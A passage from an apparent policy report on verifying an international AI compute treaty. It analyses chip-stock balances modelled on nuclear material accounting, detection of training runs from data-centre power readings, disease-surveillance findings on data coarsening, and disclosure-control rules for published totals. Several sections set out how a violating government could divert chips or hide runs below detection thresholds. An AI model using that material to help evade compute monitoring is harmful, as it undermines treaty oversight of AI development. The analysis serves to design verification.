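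A violator can also take a small number of chips from each of many sites. Removing 32,500 chips evenly from the hypothetical country's 31 sites would take about 1,050 from each, and only a site already near the bottom of its band would have to declare a lower one. The national total would fall by the full 32,500, which is a good reason to publish a total alongside the bands.

These examples all involve chips that leave the declared stock. The declared chip count doesn't change if the government runs the forbidden job on declared chips without moving them, or if it never registers a shipment of new chips.

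### How growth hides a loss

A fall in the total would attract attention, but chip stocks rarely fall. Epoch AI finds that quarterly chip sales are growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the hypothetical country's stock grows at the same rate, it adds about 1,000 chips a day. It would then add the 325 chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours, and the 32,500 for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The world as a whole adds 32,500 chips about every six hours.

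In one quarter, a country's reported stock would grow from 412,480 chips to about 519,000 if it were honest. If its government diverted 32,500 of the incoming chips, it would report 486,000. The public would see growth of 18 per cent instead of 26, and either figure is believable. Actual deliveries vary far more than that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

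By outside estimates, Chinese companies' holdings rose from 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million two years later. That series alone is not enough to tell whether the last figure should have been 1.13 million or 1.19 million. An analyst can use a total to detect a diversion only if they have an independent reason to expect a particular number.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

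Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for half a century. They start from what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors use it to determine how small a loss they have to notice.

They look for a loss by drawing up a balance for each plant over a fixed period:

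material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the result would be zero. It almost never is, because scales and chemical tests are slightly inaccurate and some material sticks in pipes. Inspectors therefore estimate the standard error of the result, which is the typical size of the discrepancy that these problems alone would produce.

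Inspectors then have to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an alarm. A lower alarm level detects smaller thefts but causes more false alarms at honest plants. The IAEA's glossary describes a common compromise, an alarm level of 1.645 standard errors, which gives an honest plant a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A real loss must then be twice the alarm level, or 3.29 standard errors, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

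A loss of plutonium can be very large before a yearly balance reliably detects it. The glossary gives an expected error of about 1 per cent of the material passing through a reprocessing plant, where workers extract plutonium from used fuel. For a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the standard error is 80 kilograms, and the smallest loss that the balance would reliably detect is 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants also use cameras and seals.

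When nuclear material is in sealed, countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers, and even one missing item is an anomaly. Chips also have serial numbers, so a chip register could in principle balance exactly. Readers lose that advantage if only totals are published, because, like inspectors measuring plutonium in solution, they have no individual items to check.

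### A balance for chips

The next table draws up a quarterly balance for the hypothetical country, using totals alone. The standard errors are assumptions.

| | H100-equivalents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 412,480 | 400 |
| Plus chips delivered | 106,000 | 800 |
| Minus chips exported or scrapped | 6,000 | 200 |
| Expected closing stock | 512,480 | 917 |
| Closing stock as counted | 511,280 | 400 |
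| Unaccounted for | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The last figure is 1,000 because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Deliveries have the largest error because a long time passes between a chip's recorded sale and its installation in a data centre. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and other sellers often record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, and that installation can take weeks or months after delivery. Scrapping is also poorly recorded. Epoch AI's own sales figures do not subtract retired chips.

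With an alarm level of 1,645, the missing 1,200 chips would not trigger an alarm. They might be sitting in crates at a port. But the true loss could also be as high as about 2,800, enough for eight simultaneous runs of 10^24 FLOP. The secretariat could choose a different alarm level:

| Alarm level, chips missing | False alarms per quarter | Chance of detecting a loss of 325 | Chance of detecting a loss of 3,250 |
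|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 25% | 99% |
| 1,645 | 5% | 9% | 95% |
| 2,326 | 1% | 2% | 82% |
| 3,090 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 56% |

No alarm level makes this balance useful against a run of 10^24. With the level set at 1,645, an honest country has a 5 per cent chance of triggering an alarm and a cheating one has a 9 per cent chance, so an alarm would be weak evidence of cheating. The balance works well against a run of 10^25, but a secretariat applying the 5 per cent rule to 40 honest countries would still have to investigate two false alarms a quarter on average, each of which could cause a diplomatic incident.

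Coarsening adds to the error. Rounding a number to the nearest unit r introduces a standard error of r/√12, and the balance contains two stock figures. If the country rounds both but reports deliveries and exports exactly, the smallest diversion that the secretariat would reliably detect increases as follows:

| Stocks rounded to the nearest | Standard error of the balance | Loss detected 95% of the time | Largest run those chips could do in 90 days |
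|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,300 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1,080 | 3,600 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 4,200 | 14,000 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 41,000 | 135,000 | 4.2 × 10^26 |

Rounding to the nearest 1,000 barely reduces the balance's sensitivity, because the figures were already uncertain by about that much. For a total of this size, it also matches the three significant figures in the chemical weapons rules. Rounding to the nearest 10,000 makes the balance four times less sensitive. A secretariat can therefore round fairly freely until the rounding unit approaches the existing error, but should be much more careful beyond that. Tenfold bands are far coarser than this, since a balance between two of them could be wrong by most of the stock.

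If the secretariat held serial numbers, as the MIRI draft proposes, most of the error would disappear. The secretariat would know which chips were in a delayed crate, so someone could go and find them, and it could identify each of the missing 1,200. The public could still receive the total rounded to 10,000.

Comparing trade totals has already revealed a discrepancy in the chip trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion had been spent entirely on H100s at their launch price of $34,000, it would have bought about 94,000 chips, but servers contain other expensive parts, so the number was probably lower. The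 comparison required no access to data centres. It worked because two governments had independently recorded the same flow and the gap was very large. A gap of 325 chips, about $11 million, would have been indistinguishable from ordinary mismatches in customs data.

### Does it help to balance more often?

Yearly balances are slow, so the nuclear industry can close them monthly or even weekly, a practice called near-real-time accountancy. How much this helps depends on how fast the thief takes the material.

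In the chip example, the two stock counts contribute a standard error of 566 chips whatever the period, while deliveries, exports and scrapping contribute 825 in a quarter. Over a year with four times as many shipments, the second error doubles rather than quadruples, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. The yearly balance therefore has a standard error of about 1,740 and reliably detects a loss of 5,740 chips.

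The next table compares this with more frequent balances. In each case, the alarm level still gives an honest country a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole year.

| Balances a year | Sudden loss detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting 5,740 chips lost evenly over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,740 | 95% |
| 4 | 3,880 | 61% |
| 12 | 3,160 | 25% |

More frequent balances help the secretariat catch a sudden diversion more reliably and months earlier. Most of the improvement comes from moving to quarterly balances. Shorter intervals add less because the error in counting the stock stays the same, and more tests require a higher alarm threshold to avoid more false alarms.

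The separate monthly tests do worse against a slow diversion. If a government removes about 480 chips a month, each month's loss is smaller than the standard error of 740. The secretariat can recover the lost sensitivity by adding the monthly results together. Each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so the intermediate counts cancel out and the sum equals the yearly balance. Safeguards theorists have shown that this sum is the best test against someone who spreads out a loss in the way that is hardest to detect, so the eleven extra stock counts don't improve the chance of catching such a person by the end of the year.

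A secretariat would want both tests, one on each new balance and one on the running sum. For chips, sudden diversion is more urgent, since 32,500 chips taken at once could finish a run of 10^26 operations in three months. A government that took 480 chips a month would need more than five years just to collect that many.

### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so an inspector who doubts last month's figures can weigh the stock again. Past computing time leaves nothing to measure again, so even a perfect accounting of chips would miss a forbidden run on declared chips.

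The closest substitute is a balance of chip-hours, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a register of what every chip did, the secretariat verifies it, and the operator must then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

Assuming 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. The provincial data centre's 12,480 chips provide 27 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, and the run would use 2.6 per cent of them. If the operator could account for 97 per cent of the hours and attributed the other 800,000 to idle chips and repairs, those hours would be enough to train a banned model. With 8-bit arithmetic, the run would need only 1 per cent of the quarter's chip-hours. Rounding each site's chip-hours to two significant figures would introduce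 an error of up to 500,000 hours at this data centre, or nearly 2 per cent.

There is also no closing stock to count, so the secretariat has to check the register by other means, such as comparing it with electricity readings or rerunning some of the declared jobs. Rerunning needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. They also warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out one large run together, so the unexplained hours at each site might look harmless. The secretariat would have to add up those hours across the country, as with the monthly plutonium balances.

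The significant quantity also has no fixed equivalent for AI. The IAEA's figure of eight kilograms of plutonium is based on what a bomb requires, and it has stayed the same for decades. For chips, the amount that matters depends on how long the violator can wait. The run that takes 325 chips 90 days could be done with 40 chips in two years. The amount also falls as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their own 10^24 limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that thresholds would have to come down over time, and that as they do, finding hidden data centres is likely to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

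The chip balance can at first detect losses of 3,300 chips, a tenth of what a run of 10^26 FLOP requires. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer can match that run with 10,800 chips after one year and 3,600 after two. Meanwhile, the country's stock is growing 2.5 times a year, and the errors in its records are likely to grow with it. Together, these trends would eliminate the tenfold margin in about 14 months. If the treaty held the stock constant and slowed the improvement in methods to 1.5 times a year, the rate Parshall assumes, the margin would last more than five years.

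## What is lost when readings are averaged over hours, weeks or regions?

Electricity readings can show some of what a chip balance misses, because different kinds of computing draw power in different patterns. Some of these patterns disappear at much shorter averaging periods than others. Of two studies from autumn 2026, one used readings taken many times a second at a single data centre, and the other used the 15-minute or hourly data that ordinary electricity meters already collect.

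### The rhythm of a training run

A large training run repeats a short cycle, often about once a second. The chips process a batch of data at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. Because they switch together, the whole site's electricity use rises and falls with each cycle. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, also proceeds in steps, but requests join and leave at every step, so the timing keeps changing and no steady rhythm forms.

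In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter on a site's main power supply could detect this rhythm. They simulated a data centre in which one main job takes 90 per cent of the peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the honest version, the main job is inference. In the other, it is a training run that cycles 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, with power dropping by about 30 per cent in each cycle.

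The rhythm drifts during a run because all the chips wait for the slowest one, and a chip can slow down when it overheats or the network is congested. To follow this drift, the detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only slightly from one piece to the next. The technique comes from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

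Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm level so that 1 per cent of honest five-minute recordings would trigger it. With a meter taking 20 readings a second, the detector caught almost every training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96 per cent when it was largest. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift.

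A 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute period is still too high for a treaty. With 288 such periods in a day, an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. The researchers therefore also combined each day's results into one verdict, and this test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days.

### Why a one-second average is too long

If a meter reports the mean over each second, every reading of a once-a-second rhythm includes one high phase and one low phase, so all the readings come out nearly equal. For a rhythm of f cycles a second and an averaging window of τ seconds, the share of the swing that survives is

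|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

The table applies this formula to a rhythm of 0.9 cycles a second. The last column shows how averaging affects a slower pattern, the four-megawatt rise during the 48-hour run at the hypothetical provincial data centre.

| Averaging window | Share of the rhythm's swing left | Rise left from the 48-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99% | 4 MW |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 4 MW |
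| 1 second | 11% | 4 MW |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.04% | 4 MW |
| 1 hour | At most 0.01% | 4 MW |
| 1 week | Practically none | 1.1 MW |
| 1 quarter | Practically none | 0.09 MW |

Detection in the simulation fell at the same point, from 94 per cent of runs with half-second averages to 32 per cent with one-second averages. The runs still caught were probably those with slower rhythms, since a one-second average preserves 64 per cent of the swing in a rhythm of half a cycle a second.

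Infrequent readings cause a similar loss even if the meter does no averaging. Detection stayed near 100 per cent at two readings a second but dropped to 33 per cent at one, because a meter that reads once per cycle measures nearly the same point in the cycle each time. A simple meter needs at least two readings a second, and one that filters out fast changes before recording would need about 3.4.

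### How far to trust a simulation

All of these percentages come from a model of a data centre. The training half is based on published measurements of real systems, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference half themselves and have not compared it with recordings from real servers. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, honest sites will set off more alarms. They say some ordinary work, such as running an AI model through a large batch of tests overnight, could cause this. They also assume that the wiring and power supplies between the chips and the meter pass the rhythm on unchanged.

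The detector detects the rhythm of a training run but does not measure the run's size, so a site permitted to train small models would trigger it every day. To judge whether a run was too large, the secretariat would also need the total energy used. Even a coarse meter provides that figure, but energy gives only a loose limit on how much computing took place.

Measured power cycles don't quite match the simulated ones. Parshall used power logs from three real jobs on 8 or 16 H100s, whose cycles lasted between 10 and 16 seconds, too slow for the frequency band that the simulated detector searches. Slower cycles can still be detected after more averaging, and a reading every five seconds would be enough to notice a ten-second cycle. The logs cannot show whether real jobs also have faster cycles, because each reading was itself an average over about a second. The half-second limit therefore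 applies to the simulated runs, and a secretariat should record power use at a large working site before it decides which meters to buy.

### What 15-minute readings can find

Parshall asks whether electricity data could reveal that an undeclared site exists. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that could go unregistered under the MIRI draft. A server with eight of these chips has a power rating of 10.2 kilowatts and typically runs at about 80 per cent of that, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling adds around 60 per cent, which brings the site to about 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site draws about as much power as 20 homes.

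The average load and the load factor (the average load divided by the peak) help to pick it out. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that run day and night bring it close to 1. Readings every 15 minutes or every hour are enough to calculate both figures, and about 85 per cent of commercial meters in the United States can already collect such readings.

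The average load alone leaves far too many candidates, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. The load factor reduces the number of candidates sharply. In a collection of real meter records, only 6 of the 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a computer model of the national building stock, the share was about 0.002 per cent.

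Parshall did not test buildings between 25 and 50 kilowatts, but if those shares also held for them, inspectors would have about 7,100 buildings to check on the first estimate and fewer than 20 on the second. The estimates are far apart, and the first collection was not a representative sample. Even the higher number is manageable, though, since the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

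Monthly energy totals are much less useful because they contain no peak, and therefore no load factor. Parshall tested them on records from 804 real meters by adding a 16-chip load to each and flagging any meter whose monthly energy rose by at least 20 per cent and stayed up for six months. Among customers whose own use was of a similar order to the added load, the test missed 17 to 26 per cent of the added loads. It also flagged 17 of the 804 meters when no load had been added. The six-month wait is a bigger drawback because it is twice as long as the typical frontier training run.

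Electricity companies already find hidden loads of this size. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kilowatts, a seventh of what the 16-chip site would draw. Parshall estimates that illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia each drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. By the early 2010s, these farms were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and the utility credits its smart-meter programme with cutting theft by more than 80 per cent.

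Operators who deliberately conceal their activity can lower the chance of detection with either kind of reading, so the results for honest or careless operators are the best case.

### Averaging over a region

A reading can also cover too large an area. The same 26 kilowatts becomes a smaller share of the total at each step up the electricity network:

| Where the meter is | The 16-chip site's share of the load |
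|---|---|
| The site's own meter | All of it |
| A small transformer serving a few homes | Half of its capacity or more |
| One wire of a local distribution line | About 1% at peak, 3–5% at the quietest time of day |
| A local substation | 0.03–0.3% |
| A regional transmission substation | About 0.01% |

Better meters would not solve this, because other customers' normal changes in load are larger than the meter's errors. At a meter on the Caltech campus carrying about one megawatt, the load jumped by 30 to 53 kilowatts about once a day for ordinary reasons. A 16-chip site drawing 26 kilowatts would not stand out from these jumps if it switched on during the day. On a quiet night, its load would be seven or eight times the typical variation.

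Subtracting the readings of individual buildings from the total makes a site easier to detect, much as nuclear inspectors subtract known flows from a plant's stock. On the same campus, the remainder varied so little that a 26-kilowatt step was five to seven times the typical variation, even in daytime. A regional total is therefore much more useful to a secretariat that also holds the individual readings than to anyone who receives only the total and cannot detect the site from it.

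The training rhythm fades in the same way. In Parshall's tests, a rhythm that was clear at a building's meter could disappear a few levels up the network, depending on how the site was wired.

### Finding a load and identifying its use

A steady draw of 26 kilowatts could come from a training run, a chatbot, a cryptocurrency mine or a cold store. Fifteen-minute readings show that something is using power constantly, but an inspector has to visit to find out what it is. The Sacramento lists worked the same way, since the data could not be used to distinguish a cannabis farm from any other heavy user.

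| Question | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| Has a large new load appeared? | Monthly energy, after a wait of several months |
| Does it run day and night? | Hourly or every 15 minutes |
| When did it start or stop? | Every 15 minutes |
| Is it training or inference? | At least two a second for a once-a-second rhythm; every few seconds for a ten-second one |
| How large was the run? | Total energy gives a rough upper limit |

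The right level of detail depends on whether the secretariat already knows about the site. If a treaty requires operators to register large clusters, an unregistered one is a violation whatever it is doing, and hourly readings are enough to start an investigation. At a declared data centre, hourly readings can show whether power rose when the operator said it would, but a two-day rise could equally come from a burst of new users. The secretariat needs faster readings to check the operator's description of the work.

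Governments could get the coarse data without installing much equipment. The fast data are harder to obtain because an ordinary electricity meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second but keeps only a running total. Apart from pilot schemes, Parshall found no American utility collecting readings from commercial customers more often than once a second. To get the fast data, a treaty would have to require special meters in declared data centres, which are few enough for that to be practical.

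### What disease surveillance has measured

Neither electricity study includes a record of real violations being caught. Public health has dealt with a similar trade-off for decades, since a patient's address helps investigators find an outbreak but also identifies the patient. Researchers have measured what happens when they blur the location, lengthen the counting period or receive the reports late.

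In *Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection* (2007), Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues created 3,000 artificial maps, each with 90 cases scattered at random and 10 more clustered in a small outbreak. They ran standard detection software on the exact locations and on 12 coarser versions, in which they moved each case to the nearest point on a grid. The software found nearly all the outbreaks from exact locations but only about 40 per cent on the coarsest grid. False detections rose from 2 per cent with exact locations to nearly 20 per cent on the finest grid, which matched the size of a Boston census tract, and increased only slowly on coarser grids.

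A larger experiment found a much smaller loss. Jones and Kulldorff (2012), in *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection*, placed 10,000 artificial outbreaks among real cases of viral lung infection in Tennessee. Replacing addresses with ZIP codes (American postal areas) lowered the chance of detecting an outbreak by only about 1.4 per cent on average, and using counties lowered it by 2 per cent. With coarse data, the software even captured about 19 per cent more of the true outbreak cases.

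The circles drawn around outbreaks were about 20 per cent wider, so they took in more people who had nothing to do with the outbreak. The share of flagged cases that belonged to an outbreak fell by 26 per cent with ZIP codes and 37 per cent with counties. Public-health officials would know there was an outbreak but have a harder time finding it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ozonoff and colleagues counted a detection only if it was in nearly the right place, and many of their outbreaks were smaller than the grid squares. In Tennessee the outbreaks were up to 48 kilometres in radius, while the average county covers the same area as a circle with a radius of 15 kilometres. Jones and Kulldorff also found that small outbreaks were hard to detect even from exact addresses. The success rate never exceeded 26 per cent, so coarsening the data could not lower it much. Coarsening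 reduces detection most when the event is smaller than the area or period used to report it and detailed data would have revealed it.

Lengthening the counting period can improve detection when reports arrive late. Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays*, worked through an infection with ten cases in a normal week, which an outbreak doubles to 20. Laboratories report only 15 per cent of the cases in the week they take the sample, and half in the week after. The table shows the effect of pooling the latest weeks:

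| Weeks pooled | Chance of detection within that many weeks | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | None |
| 2 | 71% | 0.9 weeks |
| 3 | 96% | 1.4 weeks |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1.7 weeks |

With one week of data, officials would expect 1.5 reports normally and 3 in an outbreak, a difference that often arises by chance. With three weeks pooled, they would expect 16.5 and 33. Some of the improvement, but not most of it, comes from watching for longer, since testing each new week separately would detect only about 52 per cent of outbreaks by the third week. Pooling a fourth week would detect very few additional outbreaks and add more delay. However, when Noufaily and colleagues applied the method to real infections, it was less likely to flag a spike lasting a single week.

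Daily counts can create extra work without finding more clusters. In *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections*, daily analysis of two years of data produced 194 signals belonging to 10 separate clusters, while weekly analysis produced 75 signals belonging to 12. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, a tutorial for health departments, still favors daily data because it gives faster warning and catches outbreaks that straddle two calendar weeks, but notes that weekly totals remove differences between weekdays and weekends.

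Late reports can also create false patterns. England's existing system counted cases by the week the report arrived, and it flagged a peak in norovirus that existed only because a batch of reports arrived together. It also missed a real rise in *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning. Noufaily, Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling reporting delays for outbreak detection in infectious disease data*, studied 12 infections and found that a few reports arrive extremely late and that typical delays change over the years. If laboratories speed up, recent counts rise even though no more people have fallen ill.

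Legal deadlines can shorten such delays. According to *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017*, up to 42 per cent of the diseases reported between 2003 and 2008 missed a target of three days after laboratory confirmation, and a change in the law later reduced the delay. An earlier study, *Analysis of timeliness of infectious disease reporting in the Netherlands*, compared reporting times with each disease's incubation period (the time between infection and the first symptoms), which is a better test than a fixed number of days.

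### What carries over to AI

The finding about size applies most directly to AI monitoring. Averaging over a week weakens the signal from a two-day run, just as a county total can hide an outbreak in one neighbourhood. The Tennessee result should reassure a secretariat that wants to publish regional figures, but not one that has to send inspectors. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so an alert that named only the county would leave inspectors an average of 300 buildings above 25 kilowatts to choose from.

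Quarterly filings could produce a false peak like the one in the norovirus data. If 30 operators all report at the end of March, a chart by filing date will show a surge that never happened. Reports should include the date the computing took place, and analysts should use that date.

Some of the lessons depend on how diseases behave. An outbreak usually grows from a few cases and continues until someone intervenes, so a method that takes an extra week may still catch it in time. A training run can start at full power and may end before a slower method detects it. A government that is cheating can also plan around the reporting timetable, which a virus cannot do. The detection rates from these experiments therefore can't be used to predict the rates a treaty would achieve.

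Adding up electricity readings erases the rhythm that distinguishes training from inference, whereas adding up three weeks of disease cases makes an outbreak stand out more clearly. Kimpson and colleagues pool a whole day of evidence, but only after the detector has searched each five-minute recording at full detail. A secretariat could do the same and keep only the result of each search, but it could not recover the rhythm from hourly averages.

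## Can outsiders undo the blurring?

Averaging power readings over an hour permanently removes the short-term fluctuations produced by a training run. Adding companies' chip counts together is easier to reverse, because a reader who already knows some of the counts can subtract them from the total. Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades because business surveys often cover industries with only a few large companies.

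### What a competitor can subtract

Suppose three companies own all the AI chips in a country. Company A has 60,000, B has 30,000 and C has 10,000, and the secretariat publishes only the total of 100,000. B subtracts its own 30,000 and learns that A has at most 70,000, which is only 17 per cent above the true figure. C learns only that A has at most 90,000. If B and C pooled their figures, they could work out A's holding exactly, and so could a financial adviser who worked for both.

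Statistical offices test for this before they publish a total. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for such offices, describes the usual tests. Each office sets its own k and p, and the table uses values from the handbook's examples.

| Test | The total is unsafe if | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | Fewer than three companies contribute | Safe |
| Dominance by one company, k = 90 | The largest holds more than 90% of the total | Safe: 60% |
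| Dominance by two companies, k = 80 | The two largest hold more than 80% of the total | Unsafe: 90% |
| p-percent rule, p = 25 | The rest hold less than 25% of what the largest holds | Unsafe: 17% |

If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the p-percent rule treats the total as unsafe when

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the error in the second company's estimate of the largest company's figure. The one-company test ignores what the second company knows. If two companies hold 50,000 and 49,000 of a total of 100,000, the total passes that test, yet the smaller company can work out that the larger holds at most 51,000, which is within 2 per cent of the true figure. The two-company test catches such cases but sometimes hides a total unnecessarily, so sdcTools recommends the p-percent rule.

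These tests have to count companies rather than sites. The EU requires some of its published averages to cover at least three data centres, but one company could own all three.

Company B could narrow its estimate of A further if it knew roughly what C had, and outsiders already publish such estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the capacity that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 between 551,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, with both ends of the range within 14 per cent of the central estimate. If B knew C's 10,000 to within 14 per cent, it could place A between 58,600 and 61,400.

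A total protects its contributors much better when several of them are of similar size. Epoch AI also estimates the capacity of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory, and the central figures for all five add up to 6.1 million. Suppose those figures were exact and a secretariat published the sum. Google DeepMind could subtract its own 1.6 million, but it would learn only that OpenAI had at most 4.5 million, when the true figure was 1.7 million. If it also subtracted the public estimates for the other three, its figure for OpenAI would be uncertain by about 680,000 either way, compared with about 470,000 for the existing public estimate.

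The risk is therefore greatest in countries and regions with one or two large operators. The United States has enough large companies for its national total to pass the tests, even though global ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The handbook says that offices must keep k and p secret. A reader who knows that k is 80 can infer from a missing total that two companies hold more than 80 per cent of it. A treaty body might struggle to keep such a rule secret, because governments would have to negotiate it and companies would want to know how well it protected them.

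### Why hiding one figure means hiding others

Leaving out an unsafe figure is not enough if readers can work it out from the rest of the table. In an example from sdcTools, an industry produces goods worth €56,600 million, and an office publishes the figures for two of its three branches, 47,600 and 8,002, so the third must be 998. The office has to hide a second branch's figure too, even though it is not sensitive.

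Tables with both row and column totals need more blanks. The next table adapts another of the handbook's examples, with figures in thousands of chips. To hide the figure for the government's chips in the South, the secretariat must also hide three others, because every row and column with one blank needs a second.

| | Commercial | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Hidden | Hidden | 7 |
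| South | Hidden | Hidden | 3 |
| West | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Readers can still narrow down the hidden figures. Commercial sites in the North and South have 6 chips between them, and the South has only 3 chips in total, so the North's commercial figure must be between 3 and 6. The South's government figure could be from 0 to 3.

Omitting the totals would avoid the extra blanks, but an outside analyst needs the national total for a chip balance. For this purpose, a secretariat would do better to drop the regional breakdown and keep the total.

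### Comparing one release with the next

Readers can also subtract an old total from a new one. Suppose a second data centre with 12,480 chips opens in the hypothetical country and nothing else changes. The table shows how rounding limits what readers can learn about the new centre from the two totals.

| Totals rounded to the nearest | Before | After | Size of the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412,480 | 424,960 | Exactly 12,480 |
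| 1,000 | 412,000 | 425,000 | 12,000 to 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 410,000 | 420,000 | Up to 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | Up to 100,000 |

Rounding to the nearest 10,000 conceals the site's size fairly well here. In practice, other sites would be growing too, and the country adds about 106,000 chips in a quarter. That growth can hide a violation from the secretariat, but it also hides an honest operator from its competitors.

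Frequent releases weaken the protection that rounding provides. The same country adds about 1,000 chips a day. If it published a daily total rounded to the nearest 10,000, the figure would change from 410,000 to 420,000 on the day the exact total passed 415,000. Readers would then know the exact total to within about 1,000 chips, ten times more precisely than the rounding was meant to allow. Quarterly totals don't have this weakness, because the stock grows by far more than 10,000 chips between releases.

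Two bodies can expose a figure by publishing overlapping totals. If the secretariat reported 412,480 chips nationwide and the country's energy ministry reported 390,000 at commercial sites, readers could work out that the government had the other 22,480. If both totals were rounded to the nearest 10,000, readers could still tell that the government had between 10,000 and 30,000. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 would make both totals 400,000 and hide whether the government had any chips. A secretariat therefore needs to know what national agencies publish before it chooses how to round.

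### Satellites, permits and company accounts

Analysts can also start from the data centres themselves. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a catalogue of 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the share that Koopmanschap and Barten later used. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the catalogue's coverage at 44 per cent in September 2026, across 86 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 46 per cent by 3 December, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

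The analysts usually hear of a site through news reports or company announcements. They then search satellite images for cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a local permit, implied almost exactly the same figure.

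Companies also need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications sometimes include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI explains that, to convert a power estimate into a chip estimate, analysts infer which chips the owner was buying at the time from chip sellers' accounts, remarks to investors and press reports. The type of chip matters a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment and 818,000 H100-equivalents, while Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas, has only 824 megawatts but more than a million H100-equivalents.

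Epoch AI says that about 80 per cent of the catalogue's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is precise enough to undo the blurring from a tenfold size band. Suppose an analyst estimates, with the same margin, that the provincial data centre has 12,480 chips. The true number is probably between 8,900 and 17,500. If the secretariat then publishes a band of 10,000 to 100,000, the analyst can narrow the likely range to between 10,000 and 17,500.

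Some errors are larger. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for another type and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Their figures for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia are also inconsistent. *Huawei Horinger* gives 81,000 H100-equivalents, well below the 105,000 implied by the comparison with Colossus 2.

Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for about 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

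Pictures of a building also don't show who is using the chips inside, and cloud companies often keep secret how much of a site each customer rents.

### What a series of totals gives away

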